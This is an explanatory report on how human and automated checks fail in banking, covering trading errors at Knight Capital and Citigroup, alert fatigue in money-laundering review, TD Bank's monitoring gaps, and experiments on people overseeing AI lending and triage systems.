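Warnings began at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system started generating emails while processing some customers' orders for pre-market trading. The emails mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.

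Knight had not designed the 97 emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived, so it would be wrong to call them ignored alarms. Even an employee who opened one might not have understood it, since it named a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier and the word "disabled" sounds reassuring. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by making these messages part of its monitoring. That is plausible, but the order does not give the number of similar emails staff received on an ordinary day, so it is unclear how well the 97 would have stood out.

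After the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each of them. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for every customer order. (The SEC's press release (2013) describes the 4 million as orders, while its legal order counts them as completed trades and puts the number of orders in the "millions".) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

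At the opening, senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account with a nominal limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring tool did not raise alerts or display the limits, so the person watching had to know them by heart, and the tool became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to find where the trades behind this position came from.

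For most of the 45 minutes, people at Knight knew that something was wrong and were trying to find the cause while the router continued to trade. One attempted repair made the problem worse when staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

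A simple automatic comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router might have stopped it within seconds. The SEC criticised Knight for not making this comparison. That morning, 212 orders entered the router and millions left it, a mismatch that software could have detected without any information about Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

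### Two people and $81 trillion

The SEC also thought that a simple double-check of the software installation could have prevented the loss. Banks have long relied on the maker-checker rule for payments, which requires a second person to approve what the first has entered, but a more recent error at Citigroup happened even with a second person in place.

In mid-March 2024, a check for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments totaling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. Citigroup soon cleared them, but they remained stuck. According to the Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025), the bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter the payments by hand in a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not. The bank credited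 the customer's account with $81 trillion in April.

Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), relaying the newspaper's account, reports that the payments employee and a second official both missed the error. The second official's job was to check the payment before it went for processing the next day. A third employee caught the error an hour and a half after the bank had posted the payment, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup. Gulf News' *Citi accidentally credits client account with $81 trillion* reports that, according to the bank, a payment of this size could not have gone through.

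The amount was about 290 billion times too large, so a checker who compared it with the original $280 could hardly have approved it. The press accounts contain no explanation of how the approval happened. The official may not have looked at the amount, or may have mistaken a screen full of zeros for part of the layout. They may also have been approving hundreds of other payments that afternoon. No regulator has published findings on the case, and the story comes from an internal account and people familiar with the event.

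Fortune (2025) reports that the third employee detected a problem with the bank's account balances. They were not rereading the payment instruction. The London trader had found the $444 billion error in a similar way, by opening a different system and seeing a position that made no sense. Both had a separate source of information and some idea of what it should show.

A second person adds less protection when both people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a clerk and a checker each miss one wrong amount in 100. If their misses are unrelated, one wrong amount in 10,000 gets past both. But if both are reading the same confusing screen, the checker is likely to miss the same errors as the clerk, and the figure could be close to one in 100. The checker may also relax because a colleague has already looked. A bank can reduce this risk by having the second person retype the amount from the original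 instruction, without seeing the first entry, and using software to compare the two.

### Attention, design, staffing and authority

Carelessness alone may not explain all three events, though the official findings on the two trading losses do record lapses of attention. The London trader checked one field out of several and dismissed hundreds of warnings unread, and the covering desk did not act on 284 alerts. But neither British regulator found that the trader was tired, stressed or in a hurry. Forty seconds is fast and may suggest haste, but it could equally be how long the trader always took.

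The findings on design are much stronger. The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed", partly because it mixed hard and soft warnings in one list and let traders override the soft ones without reading them. Both British regulators treated the missing limit on basket size as the main failure. At Knight, the SEC found inadequate controls in the router, the last point before orders reached the market. The router capped order prices, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders.

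Staffing contributed to the failure at Citigroup. The FCA found that the desk responsible for monitoring the bank's own orders was understaffed and had had a vacancy for a year, despite efforts to fill it. On a public holiday, when staff were on planned leave, the work passed to people who did not normally monitor suspended orders from the bank's own traders. No comparable staffing problem appears in the findings on Knight, where several people were watching.

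Citigroup's London trader had too much authority, because one person could make the order, judge the warnings about it and send it to market. Knight's technology staff had too little, or at least were too unsure of what they were allowed to do. Few employees will disconnect their firm from the stock market in the first few minutes of a crisis without knowing that management will back them. Citigroup's covering desk did not understand the alerts, but it might have hesitated for the same reason if it had.

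These findings need some caution. The regulators were enforcing rules about firms' systems and controls, so they had more reason to document missing limits and bad pop-ups than to investigate factors such as a trader's fatigue. Both cases ended in settlements. Citigroup did not dispute the findings, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's bulletin *Enforcement Watch*, while Knight neither admitted nor denied most of them. It is also easier to claim that one more control would have prevented a loss once the error is known. The claim about the basket limit is the most convincing, since Citigroup was already using that limit in New York.

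### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Regulators and journalists wrote about these events because the checks failed and the sums were huge. When a hard block stops a mistyped order, the trader corrects it and nobody outside the firm hears about it. Reported incidents are therefore good evidence of how monitors fail, but a very poor basis for estimating how often they do.

Suppose that over ten years, staff at one bank enter 5,000 seriously wrong orders and its checks catch 99.9% of them, while staff at another bank enter only ten and its checks catch half. Five wrong orders would get through at each bank, even though the first bank's checks are far more reliable.

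Counting near misses helps only a little. Gulf News reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in the year of the $81 trillion credit, but that figure omits the number of payments the bank handled, the smaller errors and any large ones that nobody found. Experts told Fortune (2025) that errors on the scale of the $81 trillion credit are extremely rare, and checkers ordinarily deal with much smaller errors that are also harder to spot.

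The same selection makes people look good as the final check. The trader found one Citigroup error and the third employee found the other, but if software had caught either error earlier, it would not have become a reported incident. These cases therefore don't show that people are better than software at catching what earlier checks miss.

A firm can learn much more about its own checks than outsiders can. It could record every soft warning that traders override and later establish how many of those orders were wrong, which would give the precision of its warnings. It could also plant errors in a test copy of its systems, such as a basket with the value in the wrong field, and see how far each one gets. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its controls one system at a time. Sending a planted error from the entry screen to the last check before the exchange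 would test the controls together, and would also show whether the people monitoring orders receive the alert and know whom to call.

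## Boredom and rare targets in money-laundering reviews

Analysts who look for money laundering, the disguising of money's criminal origin, spend their days reviewing warnings that are usually false alarms. Their mistakes are also harder to discover than a trader's. Citigroup's $444 billion order showed up within minutes as an implausible position, but a bank that lets a criminal's transfer through may never find out.

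### From a transfer to a report

A large bank handles far too many transactions for people to read, so software does the first sort. The Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2024), a court document in which an American bank admitted to years of poor monitoring, describes the usual sequence:

1. Software compares transactions with a series of rules, which banks call *scenarios*. One scenario might look for customers who receive more than a set sum within five days.
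2. When a transaction or a group of transactions meets a scenario's conditions, the software raises an alert.
3. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether the activity is suspicious. If not, the analyst closes it.
4. If it is, the analyst escalates it for further investigation or for a suspicious activity report (SAR), which the bank files with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

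According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, banks must generally file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. They also report cash deposits above $10,000, suspicious or not.

The best figures for the middle of this process come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks. Nineteen of its members reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about four for every 100 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that median held everywhere, 10,000 alerts would produce 400 SARs and 16 inquiries. The survey is old, and the lobby group wanted to show that the rules were outdated. More recent national figures count only filed SARs. ABA Banking Journal reports that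 financial institutions filed 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year, about 12,870 a day.

People in the industry often claim that over 90% of alerts are false. The claim's origin is unclear, but someone could arrive at it by subtracting the survey's four reports per 100 alerts, which leaves 96%. That remainder is a poor measure of false alarms. Analysts may have failed to recognise laundering in some of the alerts they closed. One report can cover several alerts, and some reports start with a tip from branch staff rather than an alert. The suspicion recorded in a SAR may also be wrong. Even if every closed alert were harmless, the 96% would only mean that precision was 4%, which is compatible with a low false alarm rate when crime is rare.

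FinCEN has advertised "Effectiveness +90%" for the data it collects, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that this is the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they valued the data. A better sign of usefulness is that, over two years, more than 87% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal arm recommended for prosecution had a related bank filing. That is compatible with a 4% follow-up rate, because investigators may find a useful filing for most of their cases even though most filings interest nobody.

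### What happens when there is little to find

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on watch-keeping to find out why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps. Now and then it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

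Mackworth's experiments were about how long people had been watching. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues instead varied how often targets appeared in a search task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Later experiments support this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that across many tasks, making targets rarer raises the miss rate from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. People seem to raise their threshold of evidence for answering "yes" rather than become worse at telling targets from other things, and false alarms usually fall along with hits. One leading account adds a second threshold, for how long a person keeps looking before giving up. Eye-tracking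 supports this account. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects per image and answer "nothing there" sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* raises the possibility that some misses are motor habits, because someone who has pressed the "no" key a hundred times in a row may press it again before finishing the search.

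Training does not prevent the effect, which experimenters have found in radiologists and airport screeners as well as students. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that helped people find rare targets was to break up long stretches of ordinary work with bursts of images in which targets were frequent and people got feedback after each answer. This also raised false alarms.

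### How a case file differs from a clock

The double jump on Mackworth's clock lasted only a moment, so anyone whose mind wandered missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening X-ray stays in view until the reader moves on. A case file also stays available, and an analyst can reread it or ask for more documents. The experiments on rare targets therefore resemble alert review more closely than the clock does. But participants in those experiments had to spot an object, such as a knife in a suitcase, while an analyst has to interpret text and figures, for example to work out why a florist receives so many transfers from abroad.

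Analysts file four reports per 100 alerts, a rate within the 1% to 30% range that Caruso and colleagues count as low prevalence. Targets are far rarer in sanctions screening, which checks customers and payments against official lists of banned people and companies. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or four in ten million, and some found none.

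Feedback is a more serious difference. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to say "yes" only if they learned whether their answers were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead stretched a category to include borderline cases as clear examples became rarer. Analysts seldom learn whether a customer was really laundering money, so the laboratory effect might be weak in a bank. They may still get one-sided feedback, however. A supervisor who sends back weak escalations teaches them that most alerts are false alarms, and no one corrects them when they wrongly close an alert.

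Closing an alert is also much quicker than escalating it and filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). A Bank Policy Institute survey put the average SAR at 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. The institute, a lobby group, counted all the work from alert to filed report, while FinCEN left much of it out. A tired or overloaded analyst therefore has the same reason to choose the easy answer as the loan officers who refused requests before lunch. But the bank also has a reason to file, because a regulator may punish it for a report it failed to submit. The experiments above didn't involve money-laundering analysts, so we can't tell from them which pressure is stronger, but they give banks good reason to check closed alerts as carefully as escalated ones.

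### Bored reviewers of AI output

The same problem arises when a person checks an AI system's work for rare errors. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer of Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, says people used to worry about hallucinations, but the output is now so good that the AI seems to understand the work better than bankers do. He can see how people might fail to verify it. He thinks the danger lies less in the AI agents than in managers who hand over judgements for which they remain accountable.

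The article's survey figures come from Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks. It asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and staff using unapproved AI tools (17%). Respondents chose from the vendor's short list, and the poll did not measure how often reviewers defer to a machine.

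Patrick Hall, an academic at George Washington University, told American Banker that people's brains "tune out" if they check something every day and never find a mistake. If so, reviewers would get worse as machines got better. Wolfe's results suggest that this does happen, but that fewer errors get through overall. Suppose that a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs and misses errors at the same rates as the volunteers missed targets. If half of the outputs are wrong, 7% of the 5,000 errors get through, or 350. If 1% are wrong, 30% of the 100 errors get through, or 30. Customers are much better off in the second case, even though the reviewer is less useful. The danger is greatest when the few remaining errors are the expensive ones, or when the firm has justified using the machine on the grounds that a person reviews its outputs.

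Checking properly also takes a lot of time. Hall gives a hypothetical example in which an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. The firm might as well have done the work the old way. He predicts that firms will leave those hours out of their success stories and cut the number of reviewers over time. They have a clear incentive to do so, because when verification uses up most of the time an agent saves, the quickest way to realise the savings is to verify less.

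### Machines that sort the alerts

If people are bad at searching through many false alarms, a machine could reduce the number they have to review. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at their employer, the Singaporean bank OCBC. It looks for *money mules*, customers whose accounts receive money from fraud and pass it on.

A machine-learning model gives each customer a score based on about 280 features, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out. A second program calculates how much each feature contributed to the score. A language model then turns the ten largest contributions into a short explanation, and an analyst reads it and decides. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts can investigate about 100 of them.

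In one month of live use with three analysts, the share of alerts they confirmed as mules rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, which implies that confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. The paper also reports 100 reviewed cases a week, which does not quite match 302 alerts a month. Even the old rules produced a far smaller share of false alerts than the popular claim suggests, although a confirmed mule is not the same as an American SAR.

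This is valuable because live results are scarce, but the trial covered only one month at one bank. The confirmations were also not independent of the machine, because analysts could read a fluent explanation of why the customer looked guilty before deciding. Zhang and colleagues accept that such text may influence analysts. Some of the explanations in their tests were wrong, and occasionally exaggerated a feature's contribution tenfold. To find out how much of the rise came from better alerts, the bank could ask analysts to judge some cases without seeing the score or the explanation.

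*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compares several methods on artificial alerts and transactions, with labels for the whole test set. In the full system, software fetches relevant evidence, such as the customer's profile and the bank's policies, and the language model must cite it. Further checks remove or alter a key piece of evidence to see whether the recommendation changes as it should. The table converts the results into outcomes per 1,000 truly suspicious alerts.

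| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Suspicious alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 780 | 220 | 3,550 |
| Model using summary figures | 660 | 340 | 910 |
| Model using the network of transactions | 710 | 290 | 830 |
| Language model alone | 600 | 400 | 1,340 |
| Language model with evidence | 730 | 270 | 760 |
| Full system | 750 | 250 | 670 |

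A language model used alone was the worst at finding suspicious alerts, and the crude rules were the best. The full system had the best balance between catching suspicious alerts and dismissing harmless ones. A bank that switched from the rules to the full system would miss 30 more suspicious alerts per 1,000, but its investigators would review almost 2,900 fewer harmless ones.

Although 30 suspicious alerts did not reach investigators under the full system, it could still help them find more suspicious alerts overall. The share of escalated alerts that were suspicious rose from 18% under the rules to 53% under the full system, which is close to the frequent-target condition in Wolfe's experiments. If investigators found 4% more of the suspicious alerts that reached them, they would make up for the 30 that did not. Torres and colleagues tested the machines without investigators, so whether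 investigators would improve this much is a guess.

Language-model agents go further and carry out steps of the investigation. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with separate agents for planning, identifying the type of crime, gathering outside intelligence and checking compliance. Together they draft the SAR, and a human investigator reviews and edits it. An agent that looks for evidence may search the wrong records, find nothing and treat the customer as innocent, which is a mistake a simple scoring model can't make. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), on agents that sort cybersecurity alerts, describes a design that explicitly separates an empty search from positive evidence that the activity was harmless. Agents that investigate money laundering need the same distinction.

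There is little public evidence on how these tools perform in daily work. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 18 sources on fraud and investigations. None gave a clear figure for time or cost per decision, or showed whether the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. Zhang and colleagues partly fill this gap. They report that explanations took 5.7 seconds per alert and that high scores closely matched the share of customers whom analysts confirmed as money mules.

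### Who counts the missed crimes

OCBC's 89% measures precision, and the model's hit rate is much harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues report that the model found 82% of mules in a test on past data, but the test covered only customers whom somebody had reviewed. Suppose the model scores 25,000 customers in a week, and analysts review 100 and confirm 89 as mules. If 0.2% of the other 24,900 are also mules, that is another 50, and the true hit rate is 64%. If 1% are, the hit rate is 26%, but the bank's records would be the same in both cases.

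Mistakes of this kind can feed back into the model. OCBC's training labels came from police seizure orders and analysts' decisions, and customers whom analysts had cleared were labelled innocent. The bank then added unreviewed customers and labelled them innocent too, including any undetected mules among them. A model trained on these labels would give similar customers low scores, so analysts would not review them and the labels would not be corrected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that undetected mules bias the labels.

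Wrong confirmations can spread in the same way. Age was the strongest single feature in OCBC's model, and older customers got higher scores. The researchers suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit. Analysts may also have been more willing in the past to confirm suspicions about older customers, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

Better labels would have to come from outside the bank, and they rarely do. *AMLgentex* (2025), which describes a tool for generating artificial transaction data, says that a report to the authorities doesn't confirm a crime, and that news of a conviction rarely reaches the bank promptly, if at all. Insurers have the same problem. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), the laundering labels come from an insurer's limited internal investigations, conducted without telling the customer and without systematic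 feedback from the authorities. A model trained only on those labels performed worst. Adding every claim that staff had investigated, including suspected fraud, made it better at finding laundering, perhaps because the crimes share features. But a model trained this way also learns what tends to prompt staff to investigate.

GAO found that the United States has no comprehensive data on the outcomes of its efforts against illicit finance. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* objects that people judge SARs on clear writing and properly completed boxes, which are poor evidence of whether a report helped anyone. *FinCEN files underscore urgency of AML reform*, a banking association's opinion piece in American Banker, claims that the system catches as little as 1% of illicit money. This is a rough estimate, since nobody knows how much illicit money there is, and it measures the share of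 money caught rather than the share of suspicious transactions that a monitor flags.

Researchers can count some misses by starting from known crimes. *AMLBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on tracing funds through 24 real cryptocurrency incidents, the largest of which involves about 2.62 million transfer records, and measures how completely they reconstruct the network of transfers. This gives a hit rate for real crimes, but only for the kinds that get discovered.

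A bank can also use *below-the-line testing*, in which analysts review activity that fell slightly short of a scenario's threshold. If some of it deserved a SAR, the threshold is too high. This is one of the few ways to find misses without help from the police, but it works only for activity that a scenario covers.

### The transactions TD Bank never examined

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to break anti-money-laundering law and launder money. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* puts the combined penalties for the bank and its parent at $1.8 billion. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's software did not monitor 92% of its transactions by number, or 74% by value, a total of about $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored transactions included domestic electronic transfers, most checks, and transfers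 between the bank's own accounts, and ranged from low to high risk.

No amount of alertness would have made up for this. An analyst sees only what the software flags, and the software flags only what it receives, so the bank's overall hit rate is at best

share of suspicious activity monitored × share of that flagged × share of alerts correctly escalated

If suspicious transactions had been spread evenly, perfect software and analysts would have caught 8% of them. But criminals look for gaps in monitoring. Da Ying Sze, who led one of three laundering networks that moved more than $670 million through TD Bank, told investigators that he had tried many banks and that TD was by far the most permissive.

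In 2013 regulators had already penalised the bank over a fraud run by a Florida lawyer. The software had raised numerous alerts, but the bank failed to report about $900 million of suspicious activity in time, partly because it had trained its staff poorly. Better analysts might have caught that fraud, whereas the later transfers never reached the analysts.

Other gaps were less obvious because a rule appeared to cover the activity. In August 2020 the bank added payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. These scenarios raised an alert only if a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days, so the activity that would trigger an alert "effectively could not occur", according to the plea agreement. In July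 2021 executives nevertheless told a regulator that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

Employees repeatedly pointed out the gaps and proposed new scenarios, but managers turned them down or postponed the work, often because of a policy that budgets should not grow. Boredom therefore cannot explain the gaps. The bank added no scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. It had taken several scenarios for large cash transactions offline in about 2011, intending to adjust them, and left them off for 11 years. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

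Branch employees could see activity that the software could not detect. Sze sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day into other people's accounts, and he gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Throughout 2020, a senior compliance officer received reports that marked his network's purchases of bank checks as extreme outliers.

The usual measures of a monitor's performance would not have exposed the problem. Removing scenarios shortens the queue, and removing the ones with the highest share of false positives raises precision. For transactions involving high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would not increase the number of false positives. To find such gaps, a bank has to compare everything customers can do with their money against what its software receives, and check that activity the product allows can trigger each rule. TD Bank had not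 systematically reviewed its exclusions since 2008.

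## Two experiments on people overseeing lending algorithms

TD Bank's analysts could not stop transactions that never reached them. A loan officer who reviews a machine's recommendations, by contrast, may see both the applicant's details and the recommendation, so the check depends on whether the officer overrules the machine in the right cases. Automation bias would make the officer follow the machine too often, while **algorithm aversion**, a tendency to ignore advice because it comes from a machine, would make the officer follow it too rarely.

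Two experiments on lending had conflicting results. In the first, a biased system influenced professionals as much as a fair one did. In the second, loan evaluators and an algorithm made better decisions together than either made alone.

### A biased adviser and a fair one

EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, partly to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment to test whether this oversight works. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

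To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023 and gave them two tasks. The hiring task was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. In the lending task, each applicant borrowed 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and then chose how much to send back. Applicants returned 108 units on average, so the average lender barely made a profit.

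The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would come in the top 30% on each task. The *generic* models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The *fair* models left out gender and nationality, which reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not set aside applicants for testing. A model that leaves out gender can also still reflect it through differences in income.

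Between June and August 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair to lend to or hire. Bankers earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had repaid, and human resources staff earned a small amount for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had added correctly.

One group chose without help, one had a fair model and one had a generic model. Participants with a model saw a grade for each of the applicant's attributes and an overall grade. A user of the generic model could see, for instance, a double plus for "male" and a double minus for "female". The researchers also told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair model that relying on it would prevent discrimination.

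The advice had little influence. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

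| Group | Participants | Whom the system favoured | Gender favoured in choices | Effect on nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | (no system) | Women | Germans favoured |
| Fair AI | 474 | Neither gender, neither nationality | Neither | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Men strongly, Germans somewhat | Men | Germans favoured |

The professionals who chose alone favoured women, although 51% of participants had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. (*Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found a bias towards women among human evaluators at a microlending platform.) The fair system removed the gender bias, and the generic system reversed it. Participants also tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and 60% preferred Germans overall. The fair system did not reduce the resulting nationality bias in their choices.

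### Why equal reliance lets bias through

An overseer filters out bias by overruling biased recommendations more often than sound ones. In signal detection terms, overruling a biased recommendation is a hit and overruling a sound one is a false alarm. A person who overrules both at the same rate has a *d′* (sensitivity) of zero, however sceptical they are.

In some pairs, the generic system prefers the man only because he is a man, while the fair system prefers the woman. If participants follow either system 55% of the time, they will choose the man in 55% of these pairs with the generic system and in 45% with the fair one. The difference between the systems is then 10 percentage points, compared with 100 if participants always followed the advice. Their reluctance to follow it reduces the effect of the bias, but it reduces the effect of useful advice just as much. An overseer who filtered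 out the bias would choose the woman about equally often with either system.

The generic system turned participants' choices against women. This would not have happened if participants had rejected its sexist recommendations and followed its other recommendations more often, which could also have produced equal averages.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They also conclude that participants overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic system more often when it agreed with them. But participants' preferences influenced their choices to the same degree with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. If preferences and advice each influence a choice a little, people will follow advice more often when it matches their preferences, even if they don't treat agreeable advice any differently. The results could also suggest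 that people used the AI as cover for choices they already wanted to make, but that explanation is less simple.

The same result also eases the worry that a person who wanted to discriminate might do so more precisely by starting from a fair system's accurate grades and adjusting them against the group they disliked. The researchers looked for this and didn't find it.

Participants had only been asked to pick good performers, and their pay did not depend on avoiding discrimination. The experiment measures whether professionals filter out bias on their own initiative after a warning. The EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre unit that carried out the study, concludes in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair for oversight that consists only of showing a person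 a recommendation, but reviewers whose job was to look for bias might do better.

A lender can run the same comparison on its own staff. It could take past applications, alter some of the system's recommendations to favour one group, and see whether reviewers overrule the altered recommendations more often than the originals.

### What the professionals said afterwards

Thirteen participants volunteered for interviews and group sessions after the experiment. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. This may help explain why the warning about the generic system had so little effect. If a biased system also seems good at picking people who perform well, staff may see its bias as a matter for the company to decide.

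The volunteers were happy for AI to analyse data, but less keen for it to guide decisions, and they trusted it least to judge soft qualities such as how an interview had gone. They thought they were better than AI at weighing an individual's circumstances, but had no chance to show this in the experiment. The researchers had limited the models to attributes that the participants could also see, so a participant who disagreed with the generic system was working from the same six facts.

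The thirteen volunteers also wanted guidance on when to override the algorithm, and complained that they seldom found out whether a decision had been right. So small a group cannot represent all 1,411 professionals, but money-laundering analysts also lack this feedback.

The Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends that firms let users justify their overrides, give them data on their own performance and biases, and monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. Monitoring outcomes is probably the most important, because people in the experiment also let bias through by accepting recommendations, and a firm that examines only overrides would miss those cases.

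### Loan evaluators who improved on an algorithm

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm worked together on loan applications. Tian Lu, who studies information systems at Arizona State University, discusses the result in the university's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*.

The researchers varied two things. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and they either could or could not see the algorithm's reasons for its recommendation. This produced four conditions:

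| | Reasons hidden | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited information** | Recommendation and a few facts | The same, plus the main factors behind the recommendation |
| **Rich information** | Recommendation and many facts | The same, plus the main factors behind the recommendation |

The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. According to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, this was true in all four conditions, although the size of the gain varied.

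Lu emphasises that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing them the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more selective and more effective, without making them disagree much more often. Lu gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a bank can't use his account to work out whether the gain would cover the cost of the evaluators.

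The combination wrongly rejected fewer creditworthy borrowers, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. Lu regards this as a gain in fairness, because wrongful rejections harm applicants. The Joint Research Centre instead assessed fairness by comparing the treatment of men with that of women, and of Italians with that of Germans. A lender could halve its wrongful rejections and still reject mostly members of one group among those that remain.

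Lu and Zhang (2025) looked at gender more directly in *1 + 1 > 2?*, which reports a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Human evaluators reduced the default rate, compared with the machine deciding alone, only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. Having both also narrowed the gender gaps. Lu and Zhang attribute this to "active rethinking", in which noticing a new detail leads an evaluator to reconsider others that had seemed unimportant.

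This result is stricter than a gain in all four conditions, even though the two experiments varied similar things. The outcome measure may explain some of the difference. A default rate covers only people who received loans, so it does not reflect a fall in wrongful rejections.

### Contradictions, and the cost of disagreeing too often

Wang and colleagues attribute the useful overrides to what they call algorithm self-contradiction. In Lu's description, the evaluator sees that the factors the model highlights conflict with one another or do not fit the case. For example, a system might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a long record of repayment and low debts among its main reasons. This conflict may mean that the case is close to the model's dividing line between approval and rejection, or that the applicant is unlike the people in its training data, and either would be a good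 reason to review the case again.

Differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions did not help in the same way. They led to more disagreement, but not to better joint decisions. This is a problem for the common argument that people and machines should work together because they make decisions differently. Two monitors can make up for each other's weaknesses only if someone can tell which is right in a particular case.

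Some disagreement is necessary, as the special issue's editors point out, because an evaluator who never disagrees produces exactly the algorithm's decisions. But every override of a yes-or-no decision either corrects an error or creates one. Let *b* again be the base rate of wrong decisions, and let *h* and *f* be the shares of wrong and right decisions that the reviewer overrules. Then

change in accuracy = *hb* − *f*(1 − *b*)

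Suppose that an algorithm decides 1,000 applications and gets 900 right. The table compares two imaginary reviewers.

| | Selective reviewer | Frequent objector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overruled (of 100) | 30 | 70 |
| Right decisions overruled (of 900) | 10 | 230 |
| Errors left | 80 | 260 |
| Accuracy (algorithm alone: 90%) | 92% | 74% |

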